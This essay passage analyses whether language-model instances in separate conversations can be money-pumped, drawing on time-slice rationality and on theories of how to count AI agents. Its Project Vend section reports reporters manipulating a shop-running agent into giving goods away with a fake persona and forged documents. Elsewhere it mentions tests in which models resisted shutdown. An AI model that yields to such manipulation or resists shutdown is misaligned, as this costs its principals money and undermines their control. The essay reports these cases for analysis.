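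Training may help even when consistency isn't the goal. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for forecasting real events correctly and found that its forecasts also became harder to bet against. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) targeted consistency more directly by training models against an opponent that looked for profitable bets. This cut the profit from contradictory answers about a statement and its negation about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs produced a model whose answers were consistent and uninformative. Rewarding accuracy as well solved this problem.

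### Reasoning before an answer

Goldstein's derivation treats a choice as a single step from prompt to answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and each word depends on the reasoning so far. Such a model could score each printer with a fixed formula and pick the highest scorer. Once the prompt and the reasoning contain the scores 7 and 5, the answer is nearly certain. Goldstein makes a similar point about earlier answers in a conversation, but he doesn't apply it to reasoning within a single reply.

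*Sparks of Rationality* found that models obeyed the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, more often when they reasoned before answering. One small model, Qwen3-4B, switched abruptly from a sure payment to a gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average, with little sign of the spread-out probabilities that Goldstein's derivation needs.

But reasoning only helps if it leads to the same ranking in every conversation. Separate instances might weight the three criteria differently, so their choices could still clash. Worse, careful reasoning might lead every instance to prefer whichever printer wins on two of the three criteria. Their choices would then reliably form a cycle, and an exploiter would rarely have to repeat an offer.

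### Whether different prompts justify different answers

Someone could defend the model by pointing out that the instances received different prompts. A sensible agent gives different answers when it has different information, and a change in wording can be informative.

A theorem by Dragonevskiy bears on this view. Suppose a model learns from two groups of authors who write equally much. One group asserts a certain claim and the other denies it. The first group writes formally 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 70 percent when the question is formal and 30 percent when it is informal. A trader can exploit this with tickets that pay a dollar if the claim is true, selling the model one for 70 cents in a formal conversation and buying one back for 30 cents in an informal one. The trader makes 40 cents whether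 or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't prevent this, because the predictor is already perfect.

Dragonevskiy accepts that the model has made no error as a predictor, since formal writing is evidence about which group the author belongs to. But a user's choice to ask a question formally is no evidence about the claim itself, so a model that people rely on for answers should give the same answer in both styles. On this account, the mistake is training a model to imitate authors and then using it as an adviser.

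In the trade chain, the prompts differ in the firm's holdings, its balance and the offer. The holdings could be evidence, because a firm that owns printer C may have had a good reason to buy it. So could the offer, because a supplier who wants to exchange B for C and a dollar may know something bad about B. But both are reasons to refuse, so they can't justify accepting all three offers. The defense works better if the prompts describe different offices or give the model different roles. As Andrews notes, consistency tests are based on the assumption that all the answers come from a single agent, so a failed test can't establish that there is one.

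### Whether such a model still counts as an agent

Despite his derivation, Goldstein takes widespread preference cycles as a reason to doubt that the underlying model is an agent at all. Many philosophers think that a system has beliefs and desires only if they explain its behavior well. People can meet this standard despite some intransitive preferences, because their goals explain most of what they do and we can attribute the rest to errors or biases. But Goldstein thinks that a model's token probabilities explain its answers better than any goals would.

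The more often a model's choices form cycles, the more money an exploiter can take, but the harder it is to say that the model has preferences and that the exploiter exploited one agent. If the model's choices are consistent enough to make it look like an agent, there may be few cycles to exploit. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, a simple formula for return and risk explained between 89 and 98 percent of the variation in the open-weight models' scores, and cycles were rare.

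The view is most convincing for a model that is mostly consistent but has a stable cycle in one area. A purchasing agent might choose sensibly among suppliers and delivery dates and use the two-out-of-three rule only for printers. Its preferences would explain why it accepted each offer. Because those preferences come from the weights, the next instance would accept the same offers.

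## The view that each conversation is a separate agent

A defender of the purchasing agent can say that three agents made the printer trades, one in each conversation. Monday's agent preferred C to A and paid a dollar to swap, as anyone with that preference might have done. Tuesday's and Wednesday's agents also each paid a dollar for a printer they preferred. On this view, none of the three had cyclic preferences, and the firm lost $3 because it sent three buyers with different preferences to the same supplier.

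### Two people with one bank account

People who disagree can lose money together even if each is consistent. The philosopher David Christensen made this point in 1991, as Miller recounts in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (2022). In one of Christensen's examples, he and his wife share a bank account and disagree about the weather.

Suppose a woman puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 60 percent and her husband puts it at 40 percent. A bookmaker sells her a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and sells him a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. The couple has spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whether or not it rains. The bookmaker's profit on each pair of tickets is the gap between the two probabilities, here 20 cents.

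These are the same tickets as in the earlier Dutch book, where one buyer's probabilities contradicted each other. But the wife gives 40 percent to no rain and the husband gives it 60 percent, so each spouse's probabilities add up to 100 percent. The bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from either spouse alone. The spouses may have started from different, reasonable assumptions, so Christensen saw no sign of irrationality in either.

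Christensen also pointed out that a loss spread over time has the same structure. If we replace a person's later self with a second person, the bets and the payoffs stay the same. He therefore doubted that losing money through bets at different times shows that a person is irrational.

### Hedden's time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden has turned this idea into a general theory. Hedden (2015) argues in *Time-slice rationality* that when we judge whether someone is rational, two time-slices of one person (that person at two different moments) are related in much the same way as time-slices of two different people.

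The theory makes two claims, which Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes from Hedden's book. The first, Synchronicity, is that "all requirements of rationality are synchronic", meaning they apply to how someone is at a single time. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about what you thought yesterday, or will think tomorrow, should count as evidence in the same way as your beliefs about what other people think.

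One motivation for the theory is that being rational seems to mean responding sensibly to the world as you see it, and how you see it now depends on your current mental states. Another comes from cases where personal identity is unclear. *A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski 2016) describes one that Hedden uses. A woman called Pre steps into a machine that vaporizes her body and creates two duplicates, Lefty and Righty, in different cities. It isn't clear whether Pre survives as Lefty, Righty, both or neither. But we only need to know Lefty's evidence to work out what Lefty ought to believe. If rationality required Lefty's beliefs to fit her own earlier ones, we would first have to decide whether Pre's beliefs were hers.

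Such cases are hypothetical for people but common for language models. A company can start thousands of instances from the same weights at once, and none of them has a better claim than the others to be the agent that bought a printer yesterday.

### Series of choices that end badly

Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, applies the theory to money pumps and similar cases. The argument is also a chapter of his thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). One of the thesis's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a left-wing Russian nobleman of 20 who knows that he will be right-wing by middle age. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes.

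At 20 he prefers to sign, whatever his older self will do, and at 60 he will prefer to donate to the right, whatever he did at 20. If he does both, the donations cancel out and the inheritance is gone, which at both ages he considers worse than keeping the money.

Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. We don't usually call either prisoner irrational, and he thinks we should treat the nobleman's two time-slices the same way.

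Hedden's version of the money pump uses pies, and the person with cyclic preferences starts with one of each kind. They receive every offer no matter how they answer the others, so refusing the first doesn't prevent the later ones.

People who find the loss irrational may accept that each swap made sense but object to the series as a whole. Hedden replies that nobody can choose a whole series. He argues that you rationally ought to do something only if you can do it and believe you can, and that what you ought to do depends only on your present beliefs and desires. A hiker who doubts he can cross a flooded creek isn't irrational to look for another route, even if he could have crossed. Hedden concludes that only present decisions meet these conditions. You can decide now to refuse a later offer, but your later self may reconsider.

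This excuse does not apply if the nobleman could bind his older self and knew it. In that case he ought to decide to give to the left now and nothing to the right later, and any worse decision would be irrational. An instance in a fresh conversation has much less control than he does. Monday's instance cannot pass anything it writes to Tuesday's and does not know that the supplier will be back, so it can decide only whether to make one swap.

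However, Hedden sketches a separate argument against cyclic preferences, which doesn't mention money. A preference for A over B is justified only if there is more reason to want A than B. There can't be more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A, so at least one of those three preferences must be unjustified. Under Hedden's theory, an instance is therefore excused for its part in the firm's loss, but not for having all three preferences at once.

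### Objections to judging each moment alone

Podgorski thinks Hedden makes the same kind of mistake as the ancient philosopher Zeno, who argued that an arrow never moves because at each instant it is in one place. Even if what you should believe at any instant depends only on that instant, it doesn't follow that all of rationality works this way. Reasoning takes time, and there may be rules for doing it well that, like the order "Don't move!", nobody can break in a single instant.

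In one of Podgorski's examples, a woman receives some evidence and starts reasoning about it, but lightning makes her forget it halfway through. Elsewhere, lightning scrambles a second woman's brain into the same halfway state, and she reaches the conclusion. The two women's mental states, put end to end, look exactly like one person's good reasoning, but neither woman formed a belief in response to evidence. In a reply, Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there might be rules for reasoning. He considers such rules secondary, because a way of reasoning is good only insofar as it tends to produce attitudes that are rational at each moment.

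Podgorski may be right about people, but his objection doesn't show that the three instances are one irrational reasoner. His rules apply to processes in which earlier mental states cause later ones. Something like this happens within a conversation when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a single instance can reason badly. But Monday's reasoning doesn't help cause Tuesday's. The only link between them is the firm's stock and balance, which don't show why an instance bought anything.

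Lenman objects that Hedden cares only about whether people get the right answer, not how they get there. He imagines a Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random but is always right. Hedden would seemingly have to call her rational. Lenman also notes that Hedden relies on Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any Tuesday until that day comes. Most people find this irrational, but the problem seems to be that his attitude to the same pain changes over time, which Hedden's theory isn't supposed to count as irrational.

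Another of Lenman's objections matters more for a purchasing agent. He thinks that judging each moment alone makes some sense for beliefs, because their aim is to be true, but that the aim of action is for things to go well over a long time. A firm uses a purchasing agent to get good equipment cheaply. If three conversations together waste $3, the firm gains nothing from each one being defensible. The waste is a good reason for the firm to change its system, though it doesn't show which instance, if any, made a mistake.

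If no rules of rationality apply over time, we need some other explanation of why these losses look so foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, offers one without taking a side on whether there are such rules. He begins with someone who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple and another nickel to trade back. Doody thinks people have a standing desire to tell flattering, plausible stories about themselves, because they want others to see them as good teammates. On his account, a series of choices looks irrational when the person had a chance to hide something unflattering and didn't take it.

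He compares two game shows in which a contestant puts a $50 voucher into one of two boxes and then chooses which box to take home. In the first show, she puts the voucher in with a beach vacation, then changes her mind and takes the skiing vacation without the voucher. This looks foolish, and she could have hidden her change of mind by taking the beach vacation. In the second show, she doesn't know which box contains the vacation she prefers, so she puts the voucher in the likelier one and guesses wrong. She also leaves the $50 behind, but we think she was only unlucky, because she couldn't have hidden her wrong guess by taking either box.

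Wednesday's instance is more like the second contestant, since it can't cover up a payment it doesn't know about. If Doody is right, the printer trades may look foolish partly because we imagine a single trader who remembers Monday and ought to be embarrassed.

### The agent of the context

The natural unit for this view is the agent of the context, which lasts for only one conversation. Goldstein gives an example of how such an agent could stay consistent. Suppose the conversation already contains the model's estimates that A is 30 percent likely and that B, which rules out A, is 40 percent likely. If someone then asks how likely "A or B" is, a powerful model might have only one way to continue, which is to answer 70 percent.

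We can apply this to his example of a model that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A in separate conversations. Suppose that within a conversation its choices are always consistent with what its earlier answers imply.

| First answer | Second answer | Third answer, to stay consistent | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | B over C | A over C | A, B, C |
| B over C | C over A | B over A | B, C, A |
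| C over A | A over B | C over B | C, A, B |

The ranking in each conversation has no cycle, but it depends on which question comes first. An exploiter who asks only one question per conversation can therefore get the answers A over B, B over C, and C over A, which are enough to run the trade chain. Each answer could have come from an agent that would have stayed consistent throughout its conversation. The three instances would then be like Christensen's couple with a third person added.

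It is less clear that the rankings belong to the instances in the way the couple's opinions belong to the couple. Goldstein compares the agent of the context to a resolute chooser, a person who sticks to earlier choices even when their present preferences favour something else. A resolute chooser with cyclic preferences who has picked A over B and B over C will keep A when someone offers C. Goldstein leaves open whether such a model's first answers create consistent preferences or override cyclic ones. If they create consistent preferences, none of the three agents is irrational. But if they only override cyclic ones, each instance starts with the whole cycle, and Hedden's argument about reasons applies to it before it has traded anything.

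A conversation with one offer and one reply may also be too short to contain an agent. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language model agents differ from ordinary ones, points out that a single question and answer gives us very little to identify an agent by. An ordinary agent answers consistently because of a state that the questions don't affect, but a question to a language model can change what the agent is like. If none of the three conversations contained an agent, then no agent was irrational, but denying that the purchasing agent existed would be an odd way to defend it.

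### Proposals for counting AI agents

Several recent proposals for counting AI agents give different answers to whether one agent or three bought the printers. The philosopher David Chalmers's proposal is the closest to Goldstein's agent of the context. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation-based memory threads. He calls them quasi-agents because they behave as if they had beliefs and desires, whether or not they do.

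Chalmers rejects the idea that we talk to a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* explains that he compares a conversation to an online shopping cart. A retailer's software runs the cart on machines around the world, but the customer still has one cart. A conversation can likewise move between many chips, so counting machines wouldn't tell us how many agents there are.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers two views based on personas, the characters that a model adopts, such as its usual helpful assistant. Different personas correspond to different regions of a model's internal activity. On the instance-persona view, a mind belongs to one persona in one conversation, so a conversation contains two minds if the model drifts from the assistant to a different character. On the model-persona view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in the model that produce a persona, so the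 same mind can appear in many conversations.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose counting AI agents by their goals. They want the law to be able to influence them through penalties, which works only if the penalty falls on something that cares about it. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame for what either does. The law must treat them as two agents if Betty doesn't care about Anna, because punishing Anna then won't deter Betty, but as one if both twins are satisfied whenever either gets what she wants.

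| What counts as one agent | Source | Agents in the three printer trades |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Goldstein, agent of the model | One |
| The conversation | Goldstein, agent of the context; Chalmers | Three |
| A persona within one conversation | *Where is the Mind?* | Three, if the persona never changes during a conversation |
| A persona in all its conversations | *Where is the Mind?* | One, if all three instances have the same persona |
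| A coherent set of goals | Arbel and colleagues | One if the instances share their goals, otherwise up to three |

There may be no single correct way to count agents. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. Which boundary an AI adopts can affect its behavior. According to *Persona Self Replication Experiment*, an AI that identifies with one conversation might try to keep the user talking. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when the prompt told them that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that they gave some weight to the survival of other copies.

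For the printer trades, the instances' goals seem more relevant than the boundaries between conversations. All three instances are supposed to get the firm the equipment it needs at a reasonable price. If they do have this goal, they are one agent under Arbel and colleagues' test, and that agent's choices of printer defeat its goal. They are separate agents only if each cares about nothing beyond its own purchase.

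### Disagreement as a failure of coordination

Miller rejects Christensen's conclusion that neither person in the couple need be at fault. His argument draws on the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described in 1982. Several generals have surrounded a city, and the loyal ones must all attack or all retreat, but some of the generals may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. If *t* of them are traitors, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3*t* + 1 generals in total, so one traitor requires at least four generals. A broken computer can cause the same problem by reporting different values to different machines, and so can a single computer whose successive states disagree.

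A Byzantine failure is a fault of this kind that nobody corrects. Miller argues that such failures explain all the losses that Christensen wanted to keep apart:

- When two equally well-informed people disagree, at least one has a belief that doesn't follow from the evidence, and there is no third party whom both trust to correct it.
- When someone forgets what they had for breakfast and becomes less sure of it, they have lost a probability that they could have stored.
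- When someone accepts an ordinary Dutch book, they may just have made an arithmetic mistake.

Miller therefore sees no principled reason to condemn the person who accepts an ordinary Dutch book while excusing the others. Ideally rational agents would avoid all these losses, because they would start from the same assumptions and disagree only when they had different evidence. He accepts that people can't meet this standard, and he advises couples with opposing opinions and a joint account to avoid bookmakers.

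On this account, the purchasing system is at fault because it loses its records between conversations. The comparison with faulty computers is weaker for the choices themselves, because a Byzantine fault produces values that nobody could predict from the program, whereas an instance with a stable preference cycle does what its weights make likely.

Engineers often protect a system from faults by running several copies and comparing their answers, but that also fails here. In Goldstein's example with sampling, where each instance accepts each offer with probability 0.6, the exploiter completed about 22 percent of chains. If the firm asks three instances about each offer and follows the majority, the figure rises to 27 percent. With 101 instances voting, it is about 94 percent. Extra copies help only when their mistakes differ, and here most of them tend to make the same choice on each offer,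 so voting makes the exploiter more likely to complete the cycle.

### Two people who run the same weights

Christensen's couple can reasonably disagree because they are different people, with different histories and perhaps different starting assumptions. Two instances of one model have the same training, so if their prompts give them the same evidence, any difference in their opinions must come from chance or from irrelevant details of wording.

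According to Lenman, Hedden holds that a given body of evidence supports only one rational set of beliefs and one rational set of ultimate preferences. Hedden needs a principle like this to explain why a rational person's opinions don't swing wildly from day to day, since he can't appeal to a rule about consistency over time. If the principle is right, instances that receive the same briefing about the firm can't all be rational when their choices form a cycle. The defense of the three instances works better with Christensen's more permissive view, on which rational people can disagree about the same evidence. Podgorski calls Hedden's principle highly controversial at best.

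The comparison with two people is strongest when the prompts differ in a relevant way, such as when one instance buys for a design studio and another for a warehouse. It is also somewhat persuasive when each instance would keep to one ranking for a whole conversation. But it fails if a single instance, offered all three swaps in one conversation, would pay for all of them. Christensen's bookmaker must bet with both spouses to guarantee a profit, whereas this exploiter could take the $3 from one instance alone.

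## The view that what matters is deciding separately with one purse

Christensen's couple loses 20 cents on each pair of tickets whether we count husband and wife as two agents or as parts of one. The firm with the printers likewise loses $3 however we count the instances. On a third view, therefore, what matters is whether each offer is decided on separately and whether one account pays for all of them, not how many agents there are.

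### Rabinowicz's thesis

Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that Dutch books and money pumps both assume that the person being exploited settles offers one by one, which he calls disunified decision making. Suppose someone is good at logic and arithmetic and would rather be better off than worse off. Even if her opinions or preferences are inconsistent, an exploiter who knows no more than she does can guarantee a profit from her only if she decides in this way. A unified person would look at all the offers together and choose the combination she wanted.

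Rabinowicz's earlier paper on the same subject, *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, contains a small example. Two outcomes, A and B, can't both happen. An agent gives each a probability of 50 percent, so she should be certain that one of them will happen, but she gives "A or B" only 75 percent. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on A and a ticket on B for $10 each, and buys a ticket on "A or B" from her for $15. Each ticket pays $20 if it wins.

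| What happens | Ticket on A, bought | Ticket on B, bought | Ticket on "A or B", sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$10 | −$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| B | −$10 | +$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Neither | −$10 | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 |

Each price is fair by her own probabilities. But if she considered the three tickets as a package, she would see by simple addition that refusing them all leaves her $5 better off whatever happens. She would then refuse the package, even though her probabilities would still be inconsistent.

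The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested that such an agent must be logically confused, because she likes the three tickets separately but dislikes them as a bundle. Rabinowicz replies that a bundle needn't be worth the sum of its parts. For example, a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives.

The same reasoning applies to the printers. An agent choosing among whole series of trades would never pick the one that ends with A and $97, since another ends with A and $100. Her cyclic preferences don't settle what she would pick instead. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if she would still find at least one option worth choosing when offered all of them at once, and vicious if she wouldn't. An agent who decides separately can lose money with either kind of cycle, because she compares only two outcomes at each trade.

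For Rabinowicz, then, these arguments give conditional advice: if you are going to decide separately, you should be consistent. Consistency protects the agent in the printer example. Suppose the agent gives each printer a single dollar value and pays $1 only for a printer worth at least $1 more to it. After three such swaps, its printer must be worth at least $3 more to it than A, so it can't be A.

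The advice is only conditional because some attitudes that cost money are perfectly sensible. Rabinowicz uses an example from Christensen about a person who distrusts her own future opinion, perhaps because she fears that somebody will brainwash her overnight. She thinks there is a one in five chance that by tomorrow she will consider a certain claim no more than 50 percent likely. If that happens, she now thinks, the claim will still be 75 percent likely. A bookmaker sells her two tickets today:

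- For $1, a ticket that pays $5 if her opinion drops that far.
- For $15, a ticket that pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if her opinion doesn't drop.

If her opinion doesn't drop, she loses $1. If it does, she makes $4 on the first ticket but is then willing to sell the second one back for $10, at a $5 loss, so she still loses $1 overall. It would be odd to tell her to trust a brainwashed version of herself. She loses the dollar because she waits until tomorrow to decide whether to sell the second ticket.

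Rabinowicz thinks that losses over time make a stronger case for consistency than losses from simultaneous bets. A person would need what he calls "artificial blinkers" to ignore two other bets offered at the same time, but people leave later decisions for later all the time, and often can't do otherwise.

### Levi's objection

The philosopher Isaac Levi held nearly the opposite view. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), he argued that money pumps do not prove that cyclic preferences are irrational. His reasoning, which Rabinowicz quotes at length, depends on which options the agent has. Someone facing three bets at once can refuse them all. If she accepts them, she has passed up an option that was better whatever happened, and Levi was willing to call that irrational.

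Like Hedden, Levi held that someone facing three trades on three days can't choose the whole series. She may be able to predict what she will do later, but refusing all three is never one of her options. She never takes an option when a better one is available. Levi compared her loss to a tax on her preferences. He argued that changing your preferences to avoid a tax is like deciding that the grapes you can't reach are sour, and that rationality doesn't require it.

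Levi thought cyclic preferences were irrational because they rule out a rational choice among all three options at once, which is much the same reason Davidson and colleagues gave. Rabinowicz answers that the cycle may be benign, in which case someone with those preferences can still choose rationally.

To answer the point about options, Rabinowicz changes the story so that the agent could decide on the whole series on the first day, and would stick to her decision, but never thinks to do so. She can now refuse everything, just as the person with three simultaneous bets can. If the loss counts against one of them, it should count against the other.

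Levi replied in 2006 that such an agent is irrational because she ignores some of her options, whatever her preferences are. If he is right, the loss is no evidence against cyclic preferences, and a Dutch book made of several simultaneous bets is no evidence against inconsistent probabilities either. Rabinowicz finds this too demanding, because nobody considers every available option. He thinks it is reasonable to require that if she considers an option, she also considers at least one option that is sure to beat it, if there is one. The trading agent meets this requirement. She overlooks the option of refusing everything, but she never considers accepting everything either, because she considers only whether to accept the offer in front of her.

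### Instances that can't decide together

Levi's description fits the purchasing agent's instances even better than a person, because instances without shared memory have to decide separately. In Rabinowicz's altered story the agent could have planned the whole series, but these instances couldn't have. So his reply to Levi gives no reason to call any of them irrational, and "tax" seems a fair word for what they pay.

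The firm, however, could have planned the whole series. Before Monday, it could have given every instance the same price for each printer, or told them all to refuse swaps. The firm lost the money and had a better option, so Rabinowicz's advice makes good sense as advice to the firm. If instances that can't confer will make its purchasing decisions, it should make sure they value the printers the same way.

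This advice would be the same for one forgetful buyer as for three buyers who never met, and it is compatible with Hedden's time-slice view.

### When the loss is real

For an inconsistency across conversations to cost somebody money in this way, several other things have to be in place.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| One purse pays for all the trades | The payments come from different people, and none of them has paid to end up where they started |
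| The goods can change hands repeatedly | The exploiter can't give A back at the end |
| Somebody records the holdings outside the model | Tuesday's instance doesn't know that it has C to trade |
| The exploiter keeps notes | The exploiter doesn't know which offer to make next |
| The payments exceed the cost of making the offers | The exploiter loses money too |

On this view, a money pump requires one purse, which excludes many ordinary uses of language models. Suppose three households use the same shopping assistant, and a supplier makes one of the three trades with each household. The supplier collects $3, but each household has paid $1 to swap its printer for one the assistant preferred. The households may have received inconsistent advice, but none has bought back its own printer.

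The pump can work without notes. If suppliers offered one of the other two printers at random, always for $1, an agent with perfectly stable cyclic preferences would accept about half of the offers. Every three acceptances would bring it back to the same printer with $3 less. This would take six offers on average instead of three, and the money might go to several suppliers, none of whom intended to exploit anyone.

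The cost of each offer is probably the biggest practical obstacle. In the earlier illustration, an exploiter who repeated refused offers took 69 cents per offer, so they would profit only if an offer cost them less than that on average, including any deliveries. Delivering a printer costs more than that. Software licences, event tickets or video game items would suit an exploiter much better because they cost almost nothing to hand over.

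### Project Vend

The best-known reports on agents that handle money come from Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to outwit it.

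Customers talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether it made sense to give Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they made up 99 percent of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic doesn't report who received codes before and after the announcement, so we can't tell whether the same customers got the same discount twice.

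A trial at the Wall Street Journal later in 2025 comes closer to that. In Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, the reporter Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, until it declared a free-for-all. A colleague then cited a fake company rule, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. By about that time it was more than $1,000 in the red.

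Anthropic then supplied a second version, which used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had another agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused to lower its prices. But Long came back with forged company documents, including a board decision to suspend for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

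Long therefore helped to win free goods twice, the second time after the agents had stopped giving them away. But the model had changed in between, and the forged documents were a new argument. A human shopkeeper with consistent preferences might also have stopped charging after believing them. Claudius also wasn't starting afresh each time. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that it might have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up, so too much history may have been the problem.

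Andon Labs eventually split the work between separate conversations. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with the company's founders, Axel Backlund explains that a single agent had struggled to keep up with many Slack threads. For the second phase in Anthropic's offices, the company ran parallel branches of Claudius, each specialised for a thread, which shared "a bit of memory". He also describes an occasion when another agent, Cash, told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until it had placed the order. The two agents were making decisions for one business without knowing what the other had just done, though no outsider set out to profit from it.

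Some of the second-phase results look like concessions returning in another form. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that after Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

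The shop became more profitable, and weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic had introduced newer models, customer records and set procedures, and had shown Claudius what each item cost to buy. Its employees had also grown tired of haggling. With so many changes, it is hard to say how much any one of them helped.

These episodes have a simpler explanation than cyclic preferences. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. An agent that always prefers a happy customer to an extra $5 will give the same discount in every conversation and lose money, but its preferences contain no cycle. A customer who bought a cube at a discount and returned it for a full-price refund would have come much closer to running a money pump, but Anthropic describes no such case.

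Poor record keeping can also cost a business money, even when its agent is hard to persuade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which took orders from about 25 journalists at the business magazine *Fortune* before a conference. When one of them sent it a forged letter on hotel letterhead, Vendo rejected the request. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event. A buyer with wrong records can pay twice for the same goods, whatever its preferences are.

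Project Vend suggests that most of the conditions for a real loss can occur together. The shop had one purse and kept records outside the model. Its customers could remember what had worked and try again just by sending a Slack message. But they mostly wanted cheap or free goods. Nobody offered Claudius a cycle of trades, so we can't infer from its losses whether it would have paid to complete one.

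### Whether the loss is only bad design

A critic can grant all this and still say that the firm's $3 loss reflects badly on the firm rather than on its agent. Suppose an office has one thermostat that runs the heating below 22 degrees and another that runs the air conditioning above 19. At 20 degrees both systems run, and the office pays for both. We would blame whoever chose the settings rather than call the thermostats irrational. If separate decisions and a shared bill are enough to produce waste, then waste can't be evidence of irrationality.

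Rabinowicz could largely agree, since he doesn't think that a loss shows inherent irrationality. But separate decisions aren't enough to produce the waste. If the office manager sets the heating to 19 degrees and the cooling to 22, the two systems never run at the same time, even though neither has any information about the other. The original settings were wasteful because they didn't fit together, and the same is true of the preferences that led the instances to buy C, then B, then A. Showing that those preferences are also irrational would require a different argument, such as Hedden's about the reasons for preferring one printer to another.

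## Do models contradict themselves across separate conversations?

The printer story assumes that the model's preferences form a cycle that lasts from Monday to Wednesday. Several researchers have measured whether models contradict themselves, and the results depend heavily on what they asked the models for. Some asked for probabilities, where contradictions could expose a model to a Dutch book. Others asked for choices between two items or for a selling price, where contradictions could expose it to a money pump. All of these studies recorded only stated answers. An accepted trade, in which an agent gives up something its principal owns and pays for the swap, would be stronger evidence, but it is much harder to find.

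### Probabilities from separate sessions

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 forecasts from 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They drew 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date in late 2025. In the prompt, they listed the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return.

They measured returns in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the stock usually moves in a day, and divided them into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. An event is any group of these ranges, such as "between −1 and 1". Four ranges can form 16 groups, and the test used the 14 that remain after leaving out the empty group and the group containing all four ranges. They asked each question in a separate session.

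In one unusually inconsistent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, for a total of 0.7833. When asked about the whole range from −1 to 1, it gave 0.8167. An exploiter who could trade at these prices would buy a $1 ticket on each half and sell a $1 ticket on the whole range.

| Next day's return | Ticket on −1 to 0, bought | Ticket on 0 to 1, bought | Ticket on −1 to 1, sold | Total |
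|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +60.00¢ | −38.33¢ | −18.33¢ | +3.34¢ |
| Between 0 and 1 | −40.00¢ | +61.67¢ | −18.33¢ | +3.34¢ |
| Anywhere else | −40.00¢ | −38.33¢ | +81.67¢ | +3.34¢ |

The exploiter makes 3.34 cents on three $1 tickets, or about 1.1 cents for each dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

Many combinations of bets are possible with 14 events, so Andrews and Sarkar found the best one with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. The program sets a stake *b*ᵢ for each event, positive for buying and negative for selling. In outcome *j*, the exploiter's profit is the sum of *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) over all events, where *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The program maximises the profit in the worst outcome while keeping the total staked to $1.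 If this maximum is zero, the probabilities are consistent and there is no Dutch book.

This profit also measures how inconsistent the answers are. It equals the smallest margin within which every probability can be adjusted to make the set consistent. In the example, raising each of the two parts by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the whole by the same amount removes the contradiction.

The guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 per dollar staked for the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. Their answers were therefore typically about 0.2 and 20 percentage points from consistency, respectively. The models differed much less in forecast accuracy, although the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate.

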